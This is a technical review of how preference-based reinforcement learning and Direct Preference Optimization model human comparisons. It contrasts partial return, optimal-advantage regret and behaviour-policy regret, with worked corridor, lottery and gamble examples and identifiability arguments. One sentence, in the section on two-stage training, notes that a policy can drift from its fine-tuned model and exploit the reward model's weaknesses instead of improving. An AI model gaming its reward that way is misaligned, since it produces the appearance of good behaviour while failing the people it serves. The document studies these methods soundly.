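# Direct Preference Optimization and the choice between partial return, advantage and regret

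## Learning a policy from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a system to act when nobody can write down a score for good behaviour. People look at two pieces of behaviour and say which they prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, until the policy tends to produce the sort of behaviour people chose. Researchers have applied this method to simulated robots, Atari games and language models. For language models, it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

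A comparison shows which piece of behaviour a person preferred but not the criterion they used, and an algorithm that assumes the wrong criterion will learn the wrong thing from it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a task subtracts one point for every time step, so finishing sooner is better. Two recordings each last two steps, so both lose two points, but every move is the best available in one and a mistake in the other. Someone who counts points has no preference, while someone who judges the decisions prefers the recording with the good moves, and Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will too.

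Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced for language models, learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning phase. DPO treats a whole answer as one action, so partial return, advantage and regret all rank the two answers the same way. The rankings can differ when behaviour spans several actions, and researchers disagree about which measure a learning method should use.

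The older assumption is that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards collected within each recording. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead compare "regret", meaning how far the recorded actions fall short of optimal ones. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, also proposed "regret", but defined it as how far the policy that produced the recording falls short of an optimal policy. Knox's quantity can be called optimal-advantage regret, and Cho's behaviour-policy regret. Neither is quite the regret of online reinforcement learning, which is a shortfall that a learner accumulates over many episodes (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*).

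### States, values and advantages

Reinforcement learning breaks a task into steps. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes at random. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually after multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

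Two functions measure how well things stand along the way, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the subject, gives the standard definitions. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a now, whatever π would have done, and follows π from then on. Their difference is the advantage:

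A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

A star marks the same quantities for an optimal policy, so the optimal advantage is A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s).

An agent is in a long corridor with an exit at one end. It receives a reward of −1 at every time step, with no discounting, and can move forward, stand still or move back. It starts three moves from the exit. An optimal policy walks straight out, so V* = −3. A second policy, μ, moves forward or stands still with equal probability at each time step. It takes two time steps on average to make each move forward, so V^μ = −6.

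| Action, three steps from the exit | Q* | A* | Q^μ | A^μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | −3 | 0 | −5 | +1 |
| Stand still | −4 | −1 | −7 | −1 |
| Step back | −5 | −2 | −9 | −3 |

The optimal advantage is never above zero, because no action can improve on an optimal policy. A step forward is better than what the dawdler usually does, so its advantage under the dawdler's policy is +1. The two regrets also differ for this step. Its optimal-advantage regret is 0 because the step is optimal, but its behaviour-policy regret, V* − Q^μ, is −3 − (−5) = 2 because the dawdler will go on dawdling afterwards.

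### From comparisons to a loss

A segment is a recorded sequence of states and actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used video clips of one to two seconds as segments in its experiments. The judge could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair was dropped. The resulting dataset is a list of triples, each with two segments and a label but no rewards. The segments usually begin in different states and often stop well before the task is over, so it matters how a judge evaluates the part of the task that isn't shown.

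To learn from such a list an algorithm needs a preference model, a rule that gives the probability that one segment beats another. Nearly everyone in this literature uses the logistic rule, also called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every step a score S(s,a), adds up the scores in each segment, and passes the difference through the logistic function:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic( Σ S over σ₁ − Σ S over σ₂ ), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

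Under the logistic rule, two options with equal totals are each preferred 50% of the time. An option with a lead of 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 4 is preferred 98% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule by assuming that a judge perceives each option's worth plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution.

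Cho and colleagues write the model in this general form without specifying the score, and the dispute is over which score to use. If the score is the reward r(s,a), the assumption is that people compare partial returns. If it is A*(s,a), the assumption is that they compare the quality of the decisions, and if it is Q^μ(s,a) − V*(s), that they also penalize the policy's later mistakes.

The choice changes the predictions a great deal. Suppose one segment in the corridor starts three steps out and goes forward twice, and another starts at the same spot and goes back twice. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that 50% of judges will pick the forward segment. The optimal advantages add up to 0 for the forward segment and −4 for the other, so the advantage model predicts that 98% will pick the forward one.

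Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total cross-entropy loss over the dataset. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's answer. If the judge picks the forward segment, the loss is 0.69 under the partial-return model and 0.02 under the advantage model. If the judge picks the backward segment, the loss is still 0.69 under the partial-return model but 4.02 under the advantage model.

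The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding the same amount to both leaves every probability unchanged. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, pairwise comparisons therefore identify reward differences but not reward levels, even with unlimited data. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity by normalising the learned rewards to a mean of zero.

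### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

The established method has two stages. Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to predict reward, using the loss above with reward as the score, and ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the predicted reward. The two stages ran concurrently. As the policy produced new behaviour, people compared clips of it, and the reward network was refitted to their answers. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most tasks. The language-model version first fine-tunes a model on good example answers, then fits a reward model to comparisons, and finally optimises the language model against that reward, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

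Much of the trouble arises in the second stage. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy can drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) add common problems of reinforcement learning, such as noisy gradient estimates, unstable value estimates, and the difficulty of working out which of many actions led to a result.

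A reward-free method trains the policy on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It writes the score in the preference model as a formula in the policy's own action probabilities, so minimising the cross-entropy loss trains the policy itself. DPO and the methods of Hejna and Cho work this way. Training becomes a single supervised learning problem, which is much simpler to run. One drawback is that DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas a separate reward model can score new behaviour the policy produces during training. The assumption about what people measure is also harder to revise, because it is built into the loss and there is no reward model to inspect.

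### The identity behind the direct methods

An optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning takes the best action every time. Its probabilities are ones and zeros, so they show which action is best but not by how much. To write a score in terms of a policy, the direct methods need probabilities that reflect the sizes of the advantages, so they change the objective to one whose optimal policy spreads probability across actions.

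The change uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If π_ref splits its choices 50/50 between two actions and π splits them 90/10, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping their roles gives 0.51, so the divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. If π uses an action that π_ref never takes, the divergence is infinite.

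In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the agent receives its reward minus α times this divergence at every step. The reference policy π_ref is the starting policy, which for a language model is usually the fine-tuned model. The coefficient α, which some papers write as β or τ, sets how strongly the penalty discourages departure from π_ref. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

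Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, also called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, is closely related but has no reference policy. It adds a bonus for randomness, equal to α times the entropy −Σ π(a) log π(a). Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, note that a KL penalty with a uniform reference is equivalent up to a constant, because with n actions the divergence from uniform is log n minus the entropy.

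In both versions V and Q take in the penalties or bonuses still to come, so V is no longer the plain average of Q. With a KL penalty, it is the average of Q under the policy minus α times the divergence in that state. The optimal policy then has an exact formula:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp( A*(s,a) / α )

Here A* = Q* − V* as before, and V*(s) = α log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp( Q*(s,a) / α ), the value that makes the probabilities add up to one.

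Schulman and colleagues prove it for a single decision in a few lines. Call the right-hand side of the formula π_B. Writing out the divergence of any policy π from π_B and rearranging gives

(average of Q* under π) − α KL(π ‖ π_ref) = V* − α KL(π ‖ π_B)

The left side is the agent's objective. On the right, V* does not depend on π and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π_B. Over many steps, the same argument applies to each state separately because Q* already accounts for everything that follows. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the single-decision formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Kim and colleagues state the many-step version for language models that reason in steps.

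Some numbers help. Suppose that the reference policy takes action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, that A is worth 1 and B is worth 3, and that α = 1. Then V* = log(0.8e + 0.2e³) = 1.82. The advantages are −0.82 for A and +1.18 for B, and the formula gives

- A: 0.8 × exp(−0.82) = 0.35
- B: 0.2 × exp(1.18) = 0.65

This policy earns 2.30 on average, and subtracting a penalty of 0.47 leaves 1.82. Staying with the reference policy would leave 1.40, and always choosing B would leave 1.39, because the penalty for such a large change cancels the gain. With α = 10 the optimal policy still picks A 77% of the time, and with α = 0.1 it almost never does. B's advantage is positive, which cannot happen for an optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning. Here V* includes the penalty for leaving the reference policy, so it is lower than 3, the value of the best action.

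The direct methods read the identity from right to left:

A*(s,a) = α log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

In the example, log(0.65 / 0.2) gives back the 1.18. The algorithm can replace any optimal advantage in a preference model with this log-ratio, which leaves only the policy to train. DPO makes the substitution for a single action, where Q* is the reward and V* cancels between two answers to the same prompt. Hejna and colleagues make it at every step of a segment, using the entropy version, which has no π_ref. Cho and colleagues need another term for the policy that chose the actions.

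The formula is exact for the regularised optimum, so even a method that applies it perfectly aims at a policy that depends on α and on the reference policy, if there is one. Whether the log-ratio is the right score for people's preferences depends on what the judges were comparing, which cannot be derived algebraically.

### What "suboptimal data" can mean

Papers in this field often claim to learn good policies from suboptimal data. "Suboptimal" can refer to several different defects in the data, and a method may handle one but not another.

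If the data come from a weak policy, every comparison ranks two poor attempts, and the data contain no good ones. The learner then has to extrapolate, but Hejna and colleagues warn that policies that stray too far from the data in a finite dataset perform badly, because their actions lead to unfamiliar states.

The data may also come from a mixture of skilled and unskilled policies. Two segments can pass through the same state and turn out differently because different policies were acting. Without policy labels, which record which policy produced each segment, the learner may attribute the difference to randomness in the environment. Cho and colleagues call this error likelihood mismatch, and it is their main reason for wanting to include the behaviour policy in the score.

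Luck is a separate problem for the partial-return model. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with probability one in a thousand. Buying it has an expected return of −0.9, against 0 for not buying. A segment in which the ticket wins has a partial return of 99, so the partial-return model predicts that it will almost certainly be preferred to not buying. Its optimal advantage is still −0.9, so the advantage model gives it a 29% chance of being preferred. More data does not always solve the problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a small gambling environment in which algorithms that learn which actions went with high returns fail even with infinite data. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) uses advantage functions to split a return into the part the agent caused and the part it did not.

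Finally, the labels may be wrong. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one segment is much better than the other. This assumption reduces the effect of a wrong label. In the corridor, if a judge picks the backward segment by accident, the advantage model's loss is 2.7 instead of 4.0. Researchers often test methods by deliberately corrupting labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), for example, flips 10%, 20% and 40% of them.

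Real labels can look much worse than that. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports human judgments on two datasets of a simulated hand handling a pen, which contradict the task's own reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons. The paper treats the contradictions as noise, and in a separate test with artificial noise, every preference method got worse as the noise rate neared 50%. But judges who answered at random would contradict the reward about half the time, so careless judging alone should not produce a figure of 60% unless the sample is small enough for chance to explain it. The judges may instead have been consistently comparing something other than the reward inside the clip, in which case some of the contradictions are correct answers to a different question.

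## Partial return: preferring the segment with more reward

The partial-return model uses the reward as the score in the logistic rule, so a segment's total is its partial return.

The standard version comes from Christiano and colleagues, who start with a judge that makes no mistakes. A reward function "generates" this judge's preferences if the judge always prefers the clip with the larger total reward. The logistic rule then allows for mistakes, which become rarer as the gap between the totals grows. The sum is not discounted, so a reward at the start of a clip counts as much as one at the end. Christiano and colleagues interpret this as a judge who doesn't care when things happen within the clip, and they consider a discounted sum reasonable too.

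They told judges to pick the clip in which better things happened, based only on "events you actually witness in the clip," which is close to comparing partial returns. In Atari games, judges had to ignore how many lives an agent had left and which level it had reached. The assumption that judges prefer the segment with more reward was therefore partly a prediction of how they would choose and partly a request that they choose that way. Most later work on learning from preferences has kept this assumption, as *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) points out while proposing an alternative.

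### What the sum leaves out

Knox and colleagues object that partial return ignores the value of a segment's start state, the value of its end state, and luck. They illustrate the first two with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash when the clip starts, but it steers away with only a scrape.

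Suppose that a scrape costs 1, a crash costs 100, and the first car can no longer stop when its clip ends.

| | Car heading for the wall | Car that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the start state | 0 | −1 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Value of the end state | −100 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that 73% of judges will prefer the car that is about to crash, because the scrape is the only penalty in either clip. If the first clip ran a second longer, it would include the crash, and the prediction would reverse. The problem arises when a clip ends between an action and its consequences, which is common with short clips.

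Sparse rewards are an extreme case. In chess, the reward arrives only when the game ends, so every segment from the middle of a game has a partial return of zero. This means a segment containing a brilliant move ties with one containing a blunder. Likewise, in any task that rewards only reaching a goal, all segments that don't reach the goal tie.

Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced the human judge with a program that compared the true rewards. In Atari games with sparse rewards, two clips often both scored zero, so the program labeled them equal. They argue that ties still help if they aren't too common, because a tie is evidence that two clips are worth the same. But if the data come from a policy too weak to ever reach the goal, every comparison is a tie, and a constant reward fits the labels perfectly.

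Human judges can do better than the program here. In the driving game Enduro, where an agent exploring at random seldom passes another car, the judges tended to reward any progress towards passing one. The agent trained on their answers outperformed an agent trained on the game's score, although the result with human feedback comes from a single run.

More frequent rewards don't necessarily solve the problem. Assmus and colleagues consider an agent that should reach a goal and whose reward at each step is minus its distance from the goal. An agent at distances 3, 2 and 1 collects a total of −6, and so does an agent at distances 1, 2 and 3. Under the partial-return model, judges would be indifferent between the two, even though the first agent is approaching the goal and the second is moving away from it.

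An obvious fix is to add the value of the segment's last state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model of this kind, introduced by Marklund and Van Roy, in which a segment's score is its "bootstrapped return", the partial return plus V* of the last state. Assmus and colleagues instead add the action value of the last state and action under the policy that produced the segment, and allow for some error in the judge's estimate. They reason that a judge may not know the optimal policy but can imagine the agent continuing to act as it has.

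Either repair ranks the two cars correctly, since the total is at least as bad as −100 for the first car and should be far better for the second. But neither subtracts the value of the start state, so an agent gets credit for starting in a good place. In the corridor from the previous section, an agent that starts ten moves from the exit and takes two steps forward has a bootstrapped return of −2 − 8 = −10. An agent that starts three moves from the exit and takes two steps back has a return of −2 − 5 = −7. The model predicts that 95% of judges will prefer the second agent, even though it moved away from the exit.

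### Identifiability

Even if judges do compare partial returns, their answers may not be enough to find the best policy. Knox and colleagues test this separately.

Suppose a judge who follows the preference model labels every possible pair of segments of a given length from a task, each infinitely many times. The learner then uses the same model to fit a reward function and a discount factor to the labels. The model is identifiable if, for every task and segment length, every best-fitting solution has the same set of optimal policies as the true reward function and discount factor. The learner doesn't have to recover the exact rewards, since doubling all of them, for example, changes no optimal policy.

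Identifiability depends on the information in the labels, not on how good the learning algorithm is or whether real people follow the model. Two reward functions that produce the same labels but make different behaviour optimal are enough to show that a model is not identifiable. Knox and colleagues find such pairs for partial return in three settings, and prove that their regret model is identifiable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) still cites this difference in favour of the regret model.

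### Order without size

In the first setting, judges make no mistakes. An agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky one, which wins or loses with equal probability. Losing gives a reward of −10. If winning gives +11, the risky action's expected reward is +0.5 and the agent should take it. If winning gives +9, the expected reward is −0.5 and the agent should choose the safe action.

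There are only three one-step segments: a win, a safe choice and a loss. A judge who compares partial returns ranks them in that order whether the reward for winning is 11 or 9. The labels are the same in both cases, so no amount of data can show which action is better. The labels give the order of the outcomes, but a decision under risk also depends on how far apart their rewards are.

The failure can also occur without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly for a reward of −2, or take a two-step detour. The detour has the higher return if each of its steps gives −0.5, and the direct exit does if each gives −1.5. With one-step segments, a faultless judge prefers any step of the detour to the direct exit in both cases. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a task for any fixed segment length, by making the detour one step longer than the segments. This version is easy to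 fix, because a judge who could compare the whole detour with the direct exit would give different answers in the two cases.

The usual reply to the gambling example is that real judges make mistakes, and those mistakes are informative. Under the logistic rule, if a fraction p of judges prefer one segment, the gap in partial return is log( p / (1 − p) ). With unlimited labels, the learner knows p exactly and can calculate the gap. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that comparisons with this kind of noise, between segments of any length, determine the reward of every possible transition. Without noise, the comparisons reveal little more than the order of the segments by partial return.

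How much this helps in practice depends on the size of the rewards. How often judges prefer the win to the safe choice distinguishes a prize of 11 from a prize of 9. The table gives these frequencies for three kinds of judge, with the approximate number of labels of this one pair needed to tell the prizes apart with an error rate of about 3%.

| Judge | Prize of 11 | Prize of 9 | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
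| Follows the logistic rule | 0.99998 | 0.99988 | 80,000 |
| Same, but answers at random 10% of the time | 0.94998 | 0.94989 | 80 million |
| Follows the logistic rule, all rewards divided by ten | 0.750 | 0.711 | 2,000 |

In the first row, the judge picks the safe choice over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. The second row adds the random answers that Christiano and colleagues allow for, which hide this difference almost completely. The third row supports the reply best, because when judges find the choice fairly hard, their disagreements are a good measure of the reward gap.

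Even then, the calculation depends on having the right formula for people's mistakes. If their errors follow some other rule, the learner will convert the frequencies into the wrong gaps. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the exact structure of the noise, and Knox and colleagues call this reliance "an undesirable crutch".

Knox and colleagues also ran an experiment on small grids containing a safe cell worth 50 and risky cells that paid a high or a low reward with equal probability. Each condition had ten grids, and the learner received 3,000 simulated comparisons per grid. When the risky cells paid 1,000 or −50, they were the better destination, but learning from partial return did not reach near-optimal performance on any grid, with or without noise in the labels. When they paid 100 or −1,000, it failed on all ten grids without noise and succeeded on all ten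 with it. The noise probably did little to cause this difference, since a gap of 50 between a win and the safe cell would produce a contrary label about once in 5 × 10²¹ comparisons. The fitting procedure may just have settled on a suitable reward. Learning from regret succeeded on every grid.

Skalse and colleagues also analyse judges who compare distributions of outcomes. Asked to choose between the safe action and an even chance of winning or losing, a faultless judge takes the gamble if the prize is 11 and refuses it if the prize is 9, so one answer is enough to tell the two cases apart. But a recording of a win doesn't show that the agent might have lost, so to compare distributions the judge would need to see many recordings or be told the odds.

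### A constant added to every reward

A second failure occurs however much noise there is. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the partial returns of two n-step segments by the same c × n, which leaves every preference probability unchanged.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the optimal policy without changing the labels for any pair of equal-length segments. In the corridor, the reward is −1 per step, so the agent should leave as quickly as possible. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so the agent should never leave. This problem arises whenever an agent's choices can affect how long an episode lasts, as in most tasks that end with success or failure.

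Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards to a mean of zero. This selects one constant, but there is no reason to think it is the right one. Every step in the corridor has the same reward, so subtracting the mean leaves zero everywhere, and the agent has no reason to leave or to stay.

Making all episodes the same length removes the problem, because the constant then adds the same amount to every policy's return. Christiano and colleagues also fixed episode lengths, but they did so because they thought the end of an episode gave the agent hints about the task. They therefore replaced endings such as a robot falling over with a penalty that the agent had to learn. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed lengths are common partly because partial return does badly without them.

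When a task ends, the agent is usually treated as entering an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where every step has a reward of zero. The dataset must then include segments in which the task ends early and the remaining steps are in this state. Suppose one segment spends three steps in the corridor, while another reaches the exit on its first step and spends the next two in the absorbing state. With a reward of −1 for each step before the absorbing state, the totals are −3 and −1, and 88% of judges should prefer the segment that leaves. With +1 instead, only 12% should.

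When Knox and colleagues removed such segments from a set of human comparisons, the policy learned with partial return scored −12.7, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds 50 pairs with artificial labels to each of its datasets to compensate for the same weakness.

Setting the reward after the ending to zero assumes that judges place no value on the time afterwards. The comparisons don't contain this information, and Knox and colleagues doubt that people always see it that way. Someone may value that time because they think a robot that finishes early is free to do other useful work. The learner would attribute that preference to the steps before the ending.

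Skalse and colleagues get their stronger result by making the same assumption about terminal states and allowing comparisons between segments of different lengths, including empty ones. Comparing a single step with an empty segment shows whether the step's reward is positive or negative. Their result is therefore compatible with the failure that Knox and colleagues describe.

### A discount factor that drops out

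With discounting, the partial return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A one-step segment contains only r₀, so γ has no effect on labels that compare one-step segments, even though it can change which action is best. If an agent can have a reward of 5 now or 10 two steps later, it should wait when γ = 0.9, since the later reward is worth 8.1, but take the 5 when γ = 0.5, since the later reward is then worth 2.5.

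This is the mildest of the three failures, because the designer can supply the discount factor instead of learning it. Skalse and colleagues assume that it is known, but it is hard to choose a value that matches the judges. Knox and colleagues note that people generally don't discount at a constant rate, so there may be no single γ that describes them. Christiano and colleagues fitted rewards without discounting and then trained their policies with γ = 0.995 on the robot tasks and 0.99 on Atari, so the two stages used different assumptions about time.

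This issue matters in practice for language models, since each answer is usually a one-step segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that the standard methods treat every answer in a conversation as a separate problem, which amounts to setting γ to zero. This ignores the answer's effect on later turns, which is harmless only if the conversation ends there.

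### Where the assumption is reasonable

There are conditions in which partial return and optimal-advantage regret make identical predictions. When the environment involves no chance, the optimal-advantage regret of a segment, without discounting, is

V*(start) − ( partial return + V*(end) )

If two segments start in the same state and both run until the task is over, their start values are equal and their end values are zero, so only their partial returns differ. An agent that leaves the corridor in three steps has a partial return of −3 and a regret of 0. An agent that takes one step back first needs five steps, for a partial return of −5 and a regret of 2. The gap is 2 on either measure, and both models predict that 88% of judges will prefer the shorter route. The two measures also give the same gap for segments that stop before the task is over, if they start in the same state and end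 in the same state.

The two measures should also nearly agree when the agent's prospects change little during a clip. In one of Christiano's tasks, a simulated cheetah must run to the right as fast as possible. While it stays on its feet, its prospects are about the same at the end of a second as at the beginning, so the distance it covers accounts for most of what a judge could care about. Outside these conditions, algorithms that assume partial return can still work well when people are judging decisions, because the algorithms then learn an approximation of the optimal advantage, which can serve as a reward.

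Researchers can also make the conditions hold by using comparisons of complete trajectories. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates judges who compare the total rewards of complete trajectories, and avoids short segments because labels based on their partial returns don't match human judgments. However, one label then covers a whole trajectory and doesn't show which steps led to it. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. For some tasks, comparing complete trajectories is impractical. Assmus and colleagues note that a person can hardly compare two car journeys that each last for hours.

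## Optimal advantage: preferring the segment with better decisions

The regret model scores each step by its optimal advantage instead of its reward. Knox and colleagues first define a measure for deterministic environments, then correct it for luck.

Suppose that nothing is random. Before a step, the best return the agent can still get is V*(s). After it, the agent holds the reward r and can still get V*(s′), where s′ is the next state. The regret of the step is the difference:

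V*(s) − ( r + V*(s′) )

In the corridor, an agent three steps from the exit has a regret of −3 − (−1 − 2) = 0 if it steps forward and −3 − (−1 − 4) = 2 if it steps back. Stepping back has a regret of 2 because the agent uses one time step to move back and another to return.

The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. Every state in the middle of the segment enters the sum twice, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next, and the two values cancel. This leaves the formula from the previous section:

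regret = V*(start) − ( partial return + V*(end) )

In Knox and colleagues' pair of two-step recordings, one of good moves and one of bad moves, both have a partial return of −2. An agent that starts d steps from the goal and moves away twice has a regret of −d − (−2 − (d + 2)) = 4. An agent that starts e steps from the goal and moves towards it twice has a regret of −e − (−2 − (e − 2)) = 0.

The starting distances d and e drop out, so an agent no longer gets credit for starting in a good place, as it does under bootstrapped return. The formula also ranks the two cars correctly. The car heading for the wall has a regret of 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, and the car that escapes with a scrape has a regret of −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

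### Correcting for luck

In an environment with chance, this formula can penalise a good decision that turns out badly and reward a bad decision that turns out well. The lottery ticket that costs 1 and pays 100 one time in a thousand is not worth buying, so V* is 0 before and after the draw. If the ticket wins, the formula gives buying it a regret of 0 − 99 = −99, which is lower than the regret of 0 for the correct decision not to buy.

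Knox and colleagues therefore measure the luck in each step and take it out. Luck is the difference between how things stand after the step and what the agent could have expected when it chose the action:

luck = ( r + V*(s′) ) − Q*(s,a)

Adding this to the regret of the step cancels the reward and the next state's value, leaving

V*(s) − Q*(s,a) = −A*(s,a)

| | Ticket wins | Ticket loses |
|---|---|---|
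| Regret before the correction | −99 | 1 |
| Luck | 99.9 | −0.1 |
| Regret after the correction | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After the correction, buying the ticket is the same mistake whether or not it wins. Even in an environment with chance, the regret of a segment is zero if every action in it was optimal and positive otherwise. Without chance, the luck term is zero and the two formulas agree. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* treats the two formulas as separate preference models and calls the uncorrected one, with its sign flipped, the "change in expected return".

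Lower regret is better, so the logistic rule uses the second segment's regret minus the first's, which equals the first segment's total advantage minus the second's. Assmus and colleagues print the formula for this model with the sign reversed, which would favour the worse segment.

### What regret-based labels reveal

Knox and colleagues' proof that the regret model is identifiable assumes only that more than half of judges prefer the segment with less regret, and that they split evenly when the regrets are equal. It doesn't need the logistic rule. Unlike the partial return model, the regret model is identifiable even when judges never make mistakes.

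The proof relies on regret having a known minimum.

1. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward function reproduces the true probability of every preference.
2. These probabilities put all segments in order of regret, because the majority always prefers the one with less.
3. The segments at the top of the order have a regret of zero, so they contain only optimal actions.
4. The data include every possible segment, so every optimal action in every state appears in some segment at the top.
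5. The optimal policies are the ones that choose only among these actions. Two reward functions that produce the same order must therefore have the same optimal policies.

The third step of the argument fails for partial return. The segment with the highest partial return may have earned it by starting near a large reward or through luck, so its actions need not be optimal.

In the gamble from the previous section, the risky action is worth 0.5 more than the safe one on average if the prize is 11, and 0.5 less if it is 9. Under the regret model, a prize of 11 gives the safe action a regret of 0.5 and the risky action a regret of 0, whether the recording shows a win or a loss. About 62% of judges then prefer the risky action. If the prize is 9, only 38% do. Roughly 60 labels are enough to tell the two cases apart, compared with 80,000 under partial return. If judges answer at random 10% of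 the time, it takes about 80 labels under regret and 80 million under partial return.

The regret model also avoids the other two failures. If the reward in the corridor changes from −1 to +1 per step, leaving becomes a mistake, and judges who follow the regret model change their answers. The discount factor affects even one-step segments, because V* and Q* depend on it. An agent that takes a reward of 5 instead of waiting two steps for 10 has a regret of 3.1 if γ = 0.9 and 0 if γ = 0.5.

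Optimal advantage labels contain more information than partial return labels because the judge uses more knowledge to produce them. A judge of partial return only needs to see what happened in the clip. To rate the same gamble equally whether it wins or loses, a judge must know the odds, the prize and the agent's alternatives. The theorem shows that a learner can recover this knowledge from the judge's answers, but it does not show that judges have it.

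### Learning a reward function from regret

Regret is harder to calculate than partial return. To test a candidate reward function against the labels, the algorithm needs that function's V* and Q*, which means solving the whole task. Training changes the reward function at every update, so the algorithm would have to solve the task again each time.

Knox and colleagues approximate V* with successor features, which separate what a policy encounters from how much it is worth. They describe the reward as a set of weights on features such as coins, roadblocks and the destination. For each policy in a fixed collection, they calculate in advance how often it will encounter each feature from each state. If a policy would take three steps and then reach the destination, its value is −3 + 50 = 47 when each step has a reward of −1 and the destination has a reward of 50. The algorithm can quickly recalculate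 this value for other weights. They estimate V* as the highest value in the collection.

This estimate is only as good as the best policy in the collection, and choosing a suitable collection may be hard for a complex task. Training was also slower than with partial return, and the loss was unstable, even though the experiments used only six features.

The method still did well when the labels followed its assumptions. Knox and colleagues generated 100 random deterministic grid worlds, where each preference model labelled pairs of three-step segments and then learned from its own labels. The regret model produced near-optimal behaviour in more grids at every dataset size, with and without noise. This tests how much a learner can get out of labels that fit its model perfectly, not which model people follow.

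### Whether judges can recognise optimal behaviour

The model assumes that people can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of people with little expertise in a task. They compare the assumption to a common one in imitation learning, where an algorithm copies human demonstrations and treats them as optimal or nearly so.

Assmus and colleagues object that a judge may not know the optimal policy, and so cannot meaningfully estimate how far a segment falls short of it. For example, an annotator without legal training may not know which of two legal arguments leaves the client in a stronger position.

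Suppose the corridor has a second exit that the judge doesn't know about. The agent is three steps from the familiar exit in front and two steps from the hidden one behind, so it should step back. The judge thinks stepping back has a regret of 2 and stepping forward a regret of 0, so the model predicts the judge will prefer the wrong step 88% of the time. More labels from the same judge will only reinforce the learner's error.

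A learner that fits regret to such labels can at best recover the policy that the judge believes to be optimal. Judging results can avoid this problem. If one complete run leaves by the hidden exit after two steps and another leaves by the familiar exit after three, the judge can see that the first is faster without having known about the hidden exit beforehand. So the assumption matters most when segments stop early and when the agent might find strategies that its judges would not.

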